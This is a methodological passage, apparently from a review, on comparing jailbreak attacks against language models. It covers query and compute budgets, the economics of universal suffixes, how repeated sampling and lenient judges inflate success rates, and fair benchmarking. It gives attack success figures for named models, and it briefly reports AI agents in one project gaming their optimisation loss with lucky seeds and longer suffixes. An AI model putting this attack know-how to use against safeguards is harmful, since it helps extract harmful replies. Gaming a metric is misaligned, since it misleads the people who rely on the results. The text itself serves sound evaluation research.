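| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
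| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

PAIR is last of the five with one call, third with five calls and last again with 100. Two accurate studies, one allowing five calls and the other 100, could therefore reach different conclusions about which attack to worry about. But the reversal doesn't occur on every model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead of best-of-N after 100 calls in the main test.

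An attacker can save target calls by doing more work beforehand. The next table shows the smallest budget of target calls at which each attack reached 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average number of attacker-model calls per request at that budget.

| Attack | Target-call budget | Attacker-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
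| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 |

ReNeLLM needed only one target call, but more than twice as many attacker-model calls as PAIR. Its filter, which checks whether each rewritten request is still harmful, adds model calls that neither column includes.

Counting attacker-model calls ignores differences between attacker models. When the researchers replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another, AutoDAN's average success rate on the main set of requests rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. Counting FLOPs would not have captured this difference either, because the two models are about the same size.

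Hand-written templates do especially well when the budget is a fixed number of calls to the target model. One CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B at the first attempt, more than PAIR or best-of-N achieved within ten attempts. He et al. acknowledge that their count leaves out the work of developing such templates, the number of tokens and the provider's prices.

### The argument over FLOPs

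Ehghaghi and colleagues favour FLOPs because the count does not depend on the processor, the software or how many requests run at once. It also measures gradients, rewrites and replies in the same unit. A defender who knows the hardware or the contract can convert the count into energy, time or money, and Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings by FLOPs should carry over to those units.

He et al. object that these resources are not interchangeable. An attacker can buy more computation, but a provider may suspend an account after a few suspicious messages, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can carry very different risks of detection. Outsiders can also count a closed model's replies but cannot calculate its FLOPs exactly.

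The objection is convincing for black-box attacks on hosted services. It is weaker for open models, which are four of the five targets in their main test, because an attacker can run those privately as often as they like. Target calls are also a poor basis for comparing the two families in general. An attacker who transfers a suffix uses almost entirely computation, while one who evolves a readable prompt against a hosted model relies largely on target calls. Measuring only one of these would greatly understate what one of the attacks requires.

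Attacks that make the same number of calls can also require different amounts of computation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that a model must process each new prompt from the start, but can reuse that work when it writes several replies to the same prompt. With 1,000-token prompts and 200-token replies, ten calls with different prompts require the model to process 12,000 tokens, while ten calls with the same prompt require 3,000.

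Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to combine success and cost in one score. For each request, the score is

$$z=\max\Big\{0,\;S-0.2\Big(\frac{K}{N}\Big)^2\Big\},$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $K$ is the number of extra steps and $N$ is the most the attack could have taken. A success on the first attempt scores 1, and one that uses every step scores 0.8.

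Because each attack has its own $N$, the score does not compare the effort that different attacks require. PAIR ran for up to 20 steps and lost the full 20% of its success rate on all three target models. On Zephyr-7B, for example, it fell from 60% to 48%. GCG ran for 250 steps and lost only 15% to 16%. The score counts GCG's steps only up to the one that produced its best suffix, but an attacker can't know which step that was until the run is over. It also counts every one of those steps as contact with the target, even though the attacker runs them on a private copy of the model.

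*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average money or calls used per request divided by the success rate. This gives the expected amount used per success, including what was spent on failures. Applied to the 100-call results of He and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, it gives about 18 target calls per success for TAP and 29 for best-of-N, although best-of-N succeeded on more requests. On the smaller gpt-oss model, TAP needs more calls per success, about 106 compared with 40 for best-of-N.

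An attack with a low cost per success isn't necessarily dangerous. An attack that stops after one attempt may look efficient because it succeeds only on the easiest requests. Cost per success is useful alongside a success rate but can't replace it.

### Spreading the cost of a universal prompt

All these measures count a separate search for each request, but a universal prompt needs only one search and can then be reused. Boreiko and colleagues note that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. They add that AutoDAN and random search rely on templates and suffixes that someone prepared earlier, so the measurements leave out some of the work behind these attacks.

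Zero is the right figure for someone who copies a published prompt, but not for the person who had to find it. If the search costs $U$ and the prompt serves $n$ requests, the cost per request is $U/n$. A per-request attack that costs $p$ each time becomes more expensive overall once

$$n>\frac{U}{p}.$$

For an illustration, take GCG on a model with 8 billion parameters. Computing the candidates and the gradient for one training request takes about $2.1\times10^{14}$ FLOPs per step, as in the earlier table. A search of 500 steps over 25 requests then costs

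$$U=2.1\times10^{14}\times500\times25\approx2.6\times10^{18}\text{ FLOPs}.$$

If the per-request alternative takes $10^{15}$ FLOPs, roughly as much as 20 PAIR steps under the assumptions above, the universal search breaks even on compute after about 2,600 requests. On hardware that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the universal search would take about seven hours and each per-request search about ten seconds.

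This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The request and suffix together have 100 tokens, and each step tests 128 candidates.
- All 25 requests take part in every step. Zou's group started with one and added the others gradually, which costs less.
- The first universal search works, so there are no failed runs to pay for.
- Both attacks succeed equally often. If the universal prompt worked half as often, it would need to serve twice as many requests to match the other attack's cost per success.
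- The universal prompt keeps working, and sending it costs almost nothing.

The break-even point depends most on the compute used by the per-request search, because this varies so much between attacks. Boreiko and colleagues measured a median of $3.42\times10^{16}$ FLOPs for random search on Llama-2-7B. Using that figure instead of $10^{15}$, with everything else unchanged, lowers the break-even point from about 2,600 requests to 77. If the alternative is a separate 500-step GCG run for every request, it falls to 25, because the universal search uses as much compute as 25 such runs.

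The amount of compute a GCG step uses is also uncertain. If it is a quarter of what the formula gives, as the totals reported by Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest, the original estimate falls to about 660 requests. Using 512 candidates per step, as in Zou's version, would instead raise the original estimate to about 10,000.

The division between universal and per-request searches is also less clear than the calculation implies. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many single-request suffixes are partly universal, so an attacker could try old suffixes before starting a new search, which would reduce the average computation per request. An attacker could also look for a universal suffix by optimising on single requests and keeping the best result, as Huang's group did with 50 of them. But 50 full searches would take twice as much computation as one search over 25 requests, not counting testing.

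The same calculation works for target calls. Lapid's genetic search used at least 50,000 calls, and PAIR uses at most 90 per request. If every PAIR run used all 90, PAIR would match the genetic search's total after about 560 requests. Most PAIR runs stop earlier, so the real number would be higher. In dollars, the two kinds of search can cost about the same. In *FlipJev*, searches for individual documents on nine datasets cost about $25 and universal searches about $27, and the universal suffixes could be reused on further documents without another search.

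An attacker working alone might never make 2,600 harmful requests, but a published prompt can easily reach that number because everyone who copies it adds to $n$. Timm and colleagues left GCG and other iterative searches out of their tests partly because the search is expensive, even when the resulting suffix works on many requests. That is a practical reason for an evaluator with a limited budget, but it doesn't show that the attack is expensive for the people who use it.

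Measuring the resources an attack needs matters for defences that work by increasing them. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that increasing these resources could protect a model as well as lowering the attack's success rate. Boreiko and colleagues are more sceptical. They tested random search against two perplexity filters, one based on word-pair counts and the other on the target model's own perplexity. The attack reached 62% success against both, but needed about 1.5 times its usual computation against the first and 7 times against the second. They think the second filter's apparent strength gives a false sense of security, because an attacker with more computation succeeds just as often.

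Their objection is even stronger for universal prompts, because a sevenfold increase in the compute used for the search adds little to each request when thousands of requests share it. Blocking the prompt early raises the compute per request much more. If a provider stops the universal suffix in the example after 100 requests, each request will have taken about $2.6\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, 26 times as much as a separate search. Boreiko's group expect providers to patch ready-made prompts in newer models, which would limit the prompts' value in the same way. The size of that loss depends on how many people use a prompt before it is patched.

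## Deciding and counting success

Two studies can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates because one allows more tries per request or uses a more lenient judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine when it makes sense to compare two such rates, and argue that jailbreak studies often compare rates that measure different things. They use a medical trial as an analogy. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of patients on the old drug do, that is evidence for the new drug. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate, the comparison would not be valid, however many patients took part.

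### What a success rate estimates

Researchers test a limited number of requests but want to draw conclusions about an attack or a model in general. The ASR they measure is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, that probability depends on:

- the range of requests that the test set is supposed to represent
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and the target's settings
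- the success criterion, meaning which replies count as harmful
- the rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one result

Comparing two success rates makes sense only if the studies measure comparable probabilities and measure them accurately. Even a perfect judge and unlimited requests would not make two different quantities comparable.

The term "attack success rate" doesn't specify how repeated attempts at the same request are combined. Many studies count a request as a success if any attempt worked, so allowing more attempts can by itself raise the rate.

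The choice of requests can also make success rates misleading. Chouldechova's group examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works, and answering it would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' rules. Of the ten requests about political activities, the group judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. In the earlier comparison, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model, and those rates partly reflect how many harmless questions the set contains.

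### The best of 392 replies against one

Their main example is generation exploitation, a 2023 method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. These settings control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The original paper reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

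Generation exploitation sampled eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was a success. GCG ran for 500 steps and then got one reply using its final suffix.

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, a method that counts any success among 392 replies could report a success rate of about 98%, since $1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but the two published rates can't show it. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced during its 500 steps, getting one reply to each, and counting a success if any of them worked.

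They also tested whether decoding settings help by themselves, by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely to appear.

To see how this can happen, suppose that at a low temperature two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is 20% whether each request gets one reply or 49. If each of the ten requests instead succeeds 20% of the time at a higher temperature, the success rate is still 20% with one reply but almost 100% with 49. The real change was similar but less extreme. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it on others from almost zero to a small chance,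 which is enough when there are 49 tries.

A large number of tries can also hide differences between models. If one model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and another 5% of the time, their chances of giving at least one in 392 tries are 98% and almost exactly 100%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out more generally that a procedure which succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe.

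### Asking again without an attack

The simplest check on an attack that gets many tries is to send the unchanged request the same number of times. Chouldechova's group did this with the 160 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of 50 replies counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study, the random search from Andriushchenko's group, had reached 88% with a similar number of tries. Most of the others were below 60%.

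The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. The 83% is also a poor estimate of how often repetition produces dangerous answers, because the temperature was very high and many of the requests were mild. But the mild requests made the task easier for the 17 jailbreaks too, and most of them still did worse than repetition.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 requests from AdvBench, most of them plainly harmful, to Llama-2-7B-Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero by all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% by the refusal-phrase rule, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B, a language model following written criteria. One researcher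 also read replies and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

That informal reading matters because a judge that graded all 100 replies to each request, and wrongly accepted 0.7% of them, would give a success rate of about 50% even if no attack had worked. The reader's agreement with Qwen3 makes it likely that repetition succeeded on many of these requests, though far fewer than the phrase rule counted.

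Attackers can also combine optimisation with repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that most attack studies generate only one reply per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Generating that reply takes less than 0.01% of GCG's computation, so extra replies add very little. In the paper's experiments, sampling many replies to prompts found by GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and two other attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same number of FLOPs. The 0.31 for GCG therefore probably understates what an attacker could have achieved with the same suffixes.

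### Counting tries for a set of prompts

A set of $k$ universal prompts gives an attacker $k$ attempts at each request, so the fair comparison is with $k$ suffixes or with $k$ replies to a single text. Different comparisons measure different things, as this table shows for a set of ten readable prompts.

| Ten readable prompts, one reply each, compared with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
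| Ten optimised suffixes, one reply each | Which method produces the stronger set |
| The best of the ten prompts, ten replies | Whether variety between prompts helps |
| The unchanged request, ten replies | Whether the prompts achieve more than repetition |

A prompt set's success rate is a poor guide to how well each prompt in it works. Suppose each of ten prompts works on 30% of requests, and the set succeeds on a request if any prompt does. The set then succeeds on about 97% of requests if the prompts' successes are independent, but on only 30% if they all work on the same requests.

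In the notation used earlier, with $p(s,q)$ for the probability that prompt $s$ succeeds on request $q$, the best single prompt in a set $P$ has the success rate

$$\max_{s\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[p(s,q)\big],$$

while trying every prompt once on each request gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[1-\prod_{s\in P}\big(1-p(s,q)\big)\Big],$$

if the replies are independent. Only the first formula describes a universal prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "top-1" for both kinds of rate. GPTFuzzer's paper means the best single template, whereas the comparison of 17 jailbreaks means success by any of several attempts. A reader who put the two side by side would repeat the mistake in the comparison with GCG.

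The repetition check affects the GPT-4 transfer result from Zou's group much more than the GPT-3.5 result. On GPT-3.5, at least one of four suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests. Unchanged requests succeeded 1.8% of the time, and if that figure is for one reply each, four replies could raise it to at most 7.2%, so repetition explains very little of the result. On GPT-4, unchanged requests succeeded 8.0% of the time, so four tries could reach 32%. The suffixes still did better, at 46.9%, but by much less than the comparison with 8.0% suggests.

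Changing how many replies each attack may use can reverse their ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' first comparison on Vicuna, a fictional-scenario template got one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five replies, the template had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

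If two studies used different numbers of tries, a statistical model can sometimes make their success rates comparable. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, which models how success probabilities vary between requests and uses 100 samples to predict the success rate over 1,000 tries. This requires results for individual requests, not just a published average, because a 20% average can stay at 20% or rise to nearly 100% over 49 tries, as in the temperature example.

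### How judge errors change the rate

Even with equal numbers of tries, the judge's mistakes can make one attack look better than another. For one reply per request, the expected success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Here $a$ is the true success rate, the share of requests that receive a harmful reply under the agreed criterion. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts.

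Suppose two attacks both have a true success rate of 0.3, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes for each. If it wrongly accepts 5% of the failures from one attack and 20% of those from the other, the reported rates are

$$0.9\times0.3+0.05\times0.7=0.305,$$

$$0.9\times0.3+0.20\times0.7=0.41.$$

The second attack appears more than 10 points better, although the two are equally effective. The first attack's result is close to the truth only because the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out, so a judge can get the total right while misjudging many individual replies.

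Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In an example from Chouldechova's group, two models are each truly broken on 50% of requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model and 90% and 30% on the other, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In one test by Andriushchenko's group, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

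Researchers who know both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the second attack above, this gives $(0.41-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)=0.3$. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each attack and each model, including replies that the judge rejected. The correction is unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close, because a small error in either then greatly changes the result.

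False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 failed tries, if its errors were independent. A judge that works well for single replies can therefore be unsuitable for deciding whether any of 50 replies succeeded.

### Refusal phrases and what the reply means

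Many GCG studies have used the refusal-phrase rule. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with GPT-4o's judgements of whether the content of the reply was harmful. They ran GCG ten times per request, on standard harmful requests from AdvBench and on requests for harmful code.

| Target model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
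|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | – | 12.3% |

The phrase rule gave rates 17 to 31 points higher. It didn't work at all on gpt-oss-20B, which rarely uses the listed phrases in its reasoning.

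If GPT-4o's verdicts are correct, the equation for judge error gives a minimum for the rule's false positive rate. On AdvBench, the rule wrongly accepted at least 82% of the failures on Qwen, but possibly as few as 48% on Llama. Subtracting a fixed number of points from older GCG results would therefore not make them comparable with newer ones.

The choice of judge also affected whether a new method seemed to help. Tan and colleagues tested a version of GCG that chooses tokens and suffixes partly at random. With its better setting, success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% under the phrase rule but fell from 39.9% to 37.8% with GPT-4o as judge. The rise was about one standard deviation between runs, and the fall was less than one. A study that used only the phrase rule could easily have reported an improvement.

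The tests by Nguyen and colleagues show the same problem in comparisons of suffixes with readable prompts. This table averages their results for Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
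| Unchanged request | 13% | 1% | 8% |

GCG beat AutoDAN by 3 points under the phrase rule and by 15 under the classifier, but lost by 10 under the Qwen3 judge. Both attacks had one final reply per request, so the number of tries can't explain the reversal. Each attack ran only once, and GCG for only 250 steps, so the table is not a reliable ranking. It shows that a paper could report a win for either family by choosing a different judge.

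The translation attack fell from first place to last. Of the 50 Vicuna replies to it that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

### Whether unreadable suffixes fool judges more often

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may cause more false positives than ordinary text. Gibberish can lead the target model to produce a rambling or invented reply that never refuses and repeats words from the request, but gives no useful help. Developers rarely include such replies when they train or test judges. In the generation exploitation study, for example, the judge accepted replies made up entirely of special tokens until the researchers filtered them out.

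The evidence for a general difference is mixed. In the table above, replacing the phrase rule with Qwen3 lowered GCG's rate by 39 points and AutoDAN's by 27, which fits the suggestion. But PAIR's rate fell by 71 points, even though its prompts are readable. Readable attacks can cause false positives in other ways, such as the change of subject in the earlier PAIR example about pirated files.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) provides a more direct test using human labels. It reports how well a judge called JailJudge distinguished harmful from harmless replies by Llama-3.1-8B, measured as the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailJudge achieved 0.64 on replies to GCG, its best result for any of the five attacks. This measures how well the judge ranks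 replies rather than its FPR, but it gives no sign that GCG's replies are unusually hard to judge. Unreadable suffixes may well mislead some judges on some models, but a correction that assumed they always do could be unfair to suffix optimisation.

### Searching against the judge

When an attack uses a judge during its search, the search keeps whatever scores well, including harmless replies that the judge overrates. If the same judge also gives the final verdict, as in REPRO, those replies count as successes.

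JailJudge's worst result in the same test was 0.48, on replies to GCG-REINFORCE. This version of GCG, from Geisler's group, uses a judge's scores to guide the search. The low result is consistent with the search having found replies that judges score wrongly. Part of the large gain Geisler's group reported could therefore come from judge error, and only human labels could show how much.

An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes without optimising against the judge. Best-of-N keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison by Schwinn's group, it chose from up to 10,000 replies and had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also considered harmful.

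A trained version of StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, first selected the replies for labelling. People labelled 6,642 replies that it had accepted and rated 5,205 (78%) as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were less common, so most of the replies must have been harmless.) Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT to measure the benefit of repeated sampling, so some of their 37-point gain may also be false positives.

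Multiplying by precision can understate success when a request has several accepted replies. If each has a 22% chance of being harmful, and the errors are independent, ten accepted replies give a 92% chance that at least one is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The true chance would be lower than 92% if the errors are not independent, which is likely because a judge that wrongly accepts one reply to a request will often wrongly accept similar ones.

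### How far to trust current judges

Schwinn's group tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six judges on two other sets of human-labelled replies. On a set of 400 that includes replies to GCG, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. JADES breaks each request into smaller questions and scores each answer. A version of StrongREJECT that gives written criteria to a language model agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time.

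HarmBench's classifier matched human judgements on 88.3% of Mu's 400 replies, but its accuracy was as low as 45% on Schwinn's replies to unmodified requests. How the replies were selected probably explains most of the gap. Mu's set includes refusals, which are easy to classify, whereas Schwinn's contains only replies that StrongREJECT had already scored as successful.

Mu's other set has no refusals, and JADES did even better on it, with 95.2% agreement. But all 330 replies came from GPT-4o mini, and none were to GCG prompts. Only 73 were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time. One of the weaker judges reached 85.5% agreement, yet more than a third of the replies it accepted were failures.

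The harder replies matter especially for attacks with many tries, because selecting the highest-scoring reply tends to select the judge's mistakes. If JADES's false positive rate of 5.8% applied independently to each of 50 replies, it would count 95% of requests as successes even when all 50 replies had failed. The real figure should be much lower, since most failed replies are plain refusals, which a good judge rarely counts as successes. Still, 92% agreement on single replies does not guarantee an accurate best-of-50 success rate.

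Some recent studies use one judge to guide the search and others to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer guided the attacks, then five models from different companies reviewed each apparent success. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of them rated it harmful. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that success rates fell when three judges had to agree, especially for attacks whose own judges had been lenient.

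A panel of judges removes errors that its members don't share, but Schwinn's group found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. According to the red-team study, using the same panel for every model preserves the differences between models. That holds only if the panel makes similar errors on each model. In the example with rates of 46% and 60%, the same judge scored two models that had the same true success rate.

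## Designing a fair comparison

People who ask whether suffix optimisation or prompt optimisation is stronger may be asking different questions, and each question needs a different experiment. Someone who builds optimisers wants to know which search algorithm finds better texts. A developer deciding whether to block gibberish wants to know which kind of text is more dangerous. A security team wants to know which attack a particular adversary would choose, and that adversary doesn't care whether the success comes from the algorithm or from a template someone else wrote.

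| Question | Keep the same | Vary | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which search algorithm is better? | Allowed text, score, seed text, length, computation | Search procedure | Score reached on new requests |
| Which kind of text is more dangerous? | Search procedure, score, seed text, computation | Limit on the text | ASR on held-out requests |
| Which attack would this adversary choose? | The adversary's access, resources and skill | The whole attack, at its best settings | ASR on the adversary's target, and the cost |

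The random search from Andriushchenko's group would probably do very well in the third experiment, which allows a long hand-written template. In the first, it would have to run without the template, or every other method would have to use the template too.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak method as a procedure that takes three inputs and returns a set of prompts. With slightly different symbols,

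$$P=\mathcal{T}(f_0,D_0,\ell_0),$$

where $f_0$ is the source model, $D_0$ the requests used in the search and $\ell_0$ the judge or score that guides it. The test has its own model $f$, requests $D$ and judge $\ell$. Two methods have had the same opportunity only if they received the same three inputs.

### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can find out which part of an attack matters by replacing only that part: the search procedure, the score, the allowed text or the seed text. Wu and colleagues did this twice with ECHO, on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, first changing only the score and then only the search procedure. The table gives the mean harmfulness of the replies, rated from 0 to 1 by StrongREJECT.

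| Part changed | Version | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Random numbers | 0.062 |
| | Words shared by request and reply | 0.099 |
| | Probability of an agreeing opening | 0.253 |
| | Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.793 |
| Search | Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt | 0.161 |
| | Greedy search from the best prompt so far | 0.376 |
| | Plain beam search | 0.626 |
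| | ECHO's full search | 0.793 |

Scoring edits by the harmfulness of the reply instead of the probability of an agreeing opening raised the result from 0.253 to 0.793. A random score is a useful control because it shows what the same edits achieve without guidance.

The two halves of the table also show that a better score helps much more in some searches than in others, so no fixed share of the improvement can be attributed to the score. Simulated annealing with the better score reached only 0.161, less than the full search reached with the weaker one. Testing all four scores with all four searches would take 16 experiments, and the table covers seven of them. The last step, from plain beam search to ECHO, also adds three features at once, so the table can't show which of them helped.

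Even a controlled swap can favour one side. Wu's group tuned how often ECHO makes each kind of edit, using the harmfulness score as the target. If they kept those settings for the other scores, as the description suggests, they tested the agreeing-opening score with settings tuned for the harmfulness score. Its opening was also a short generic phrase, whereas Zou's openings restate the request. So 0.253 may understate how well that kind of score can work, although the gap of 0.54 is probably too large for these details to explain.

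A shared stopping rule can also be unequal, because the same threshold can mean very different things for two scores. ECHO normally stops when the score reaches 0.8. On the scale that Wu and colleagues used for the agreeing opening, 0.8 corresponds to an average probability of only about 2.7% per token, at which the model would almost never begin that way. Both versions took about 82 seconds per request, so the rule probably didn't cut one of them short here.

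The allowed text is harder to vary, because some searches work with only one kind of text. GCG's token swaps can't rewrite a sentence, and an attacker model seldom writes gibberish. A genetic algorithm or random search can produce both, so an evaluator could run one of these with and without a limit like the one in Boreiko's study. The result would apply only to that search, since a different one might perform better under the limit.

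Seed texts are easy to swap. Hsu and colleagues, for example, ran three methods from the same three sets of templates. The results should also report the unedited seed's success rate separately. If a template already succeeds on 70% of requests and the optimised version succeeds on 75%, the search added 5 percentage points.

### Tuning both sides equally

Developers of a new attack often spend weeks tuning it but run older methods with default settings, an advantage that the method section doesn't mention. *Claudini* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. In that project, AI agents designed new suffix optimisers, with 33 earlier methods as baselines.

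Every method had $10^{17}$ FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output a randomly chosen ten-token sequence. This task suits the first question in the table above because knowing how to get around a refusal gives no advantage, and no judge is needed. The loss on new target sequences measures how well the algorithm optimises.

For the same reason, the ranking is weak evidence of which method is the best jailbreak. The researchers removed parts designed for jailbreaking, such as hand-written templates and rewards from a judge. Geisler's version of GCG, which had roughly doubled GCG's success on two Llama models, finished near the bottom without its judge. The random search from Andriushchenko's group also did badly. *Claudini* warns that a low rank here doesn't mean a method is weak.

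The researchers then tuned 25 of the earlier methods with Optuna, a program that chooses each new combination of settings from the results so far, giving each method 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The next table shows the loss on new targets for five of these methods, where lower is better. I-GCG and TAO-Attack are later variants of GCG, MAC is the momentum method from Zhang and Wei, and ADC optimises blends of tokens.

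| Method | Qwen, default | Qwen, tuned | Four other models, default | Four other models, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| TAO-Attack | 5.16 | 5.55 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |

With default settings, TAO-Attack clearly beat GCG, with a lower average loss over all five models (3.26 compared with 4.43). After tuning, GCG also reached 3.26, while TAO-Attack got slightly worse, at 3.46. Losses varied too much between targets for this difference to show that GCG is better, but TAO-Attack's lead had disappeared. Researchers who compared it with an untuned GCG would have attributed the whole lead to the new algorithm.

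Tuning can also overfit. One combination of GCG variants reduced the loss from 3.78 to 1.70 on the targets used for tuning, but only from 4.02 to 2.45 on new ones. ADC improved a great deal on Qwen but became worse on all four other models. An evaluator should therefore choose settings on requests and models used in neither the tuning nor the final test.

The agents also found ways to lower the training loss without improving the algorithm. In one run they lengthened the suffix, searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. None of this helped on new targets. People can do the same without meaning to cheat, so the rules of a comparison should fix the maximum suffix length, the number of random seeds and the starting text. In a separate test on an open safeguard model, the agents' best methods succeeded more often than any earlier method.

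*Claudini* asks anyone who proposes a new attack to tune the baselines as thoroughly as the new method. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* asks researchers to report the results of every setting they test, while accepting that nobody can test every setting of GCG or PAIR. It gives the example of two attacks with headline success rates of 80% and 50%. These rates aren't comparable if the first comes from one exceptional setting and the second is close to that attack's average.

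### Published settings or equal budgets

Evaluators disagree about whether to run each attack as its designers intended or give every attack the same budget. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran all of them on ten models with the same requests and judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, because imposing a common budget might stop it from working as intended.

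He and colleagues took the second approach, and their configurations show that the worry is reasonable. To fit AutoDAN within 100 calls, they used a population of ten prompts and at most eight generations, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with 256 candidates per step. He and colleagues also ran PAIR for up to 100 revisions, each based on the previous reply, whereas Chao and colleagues had used 30 separate conversations of at most three attempts each. Poor results for these versions don't show that the original methods perform poorly.

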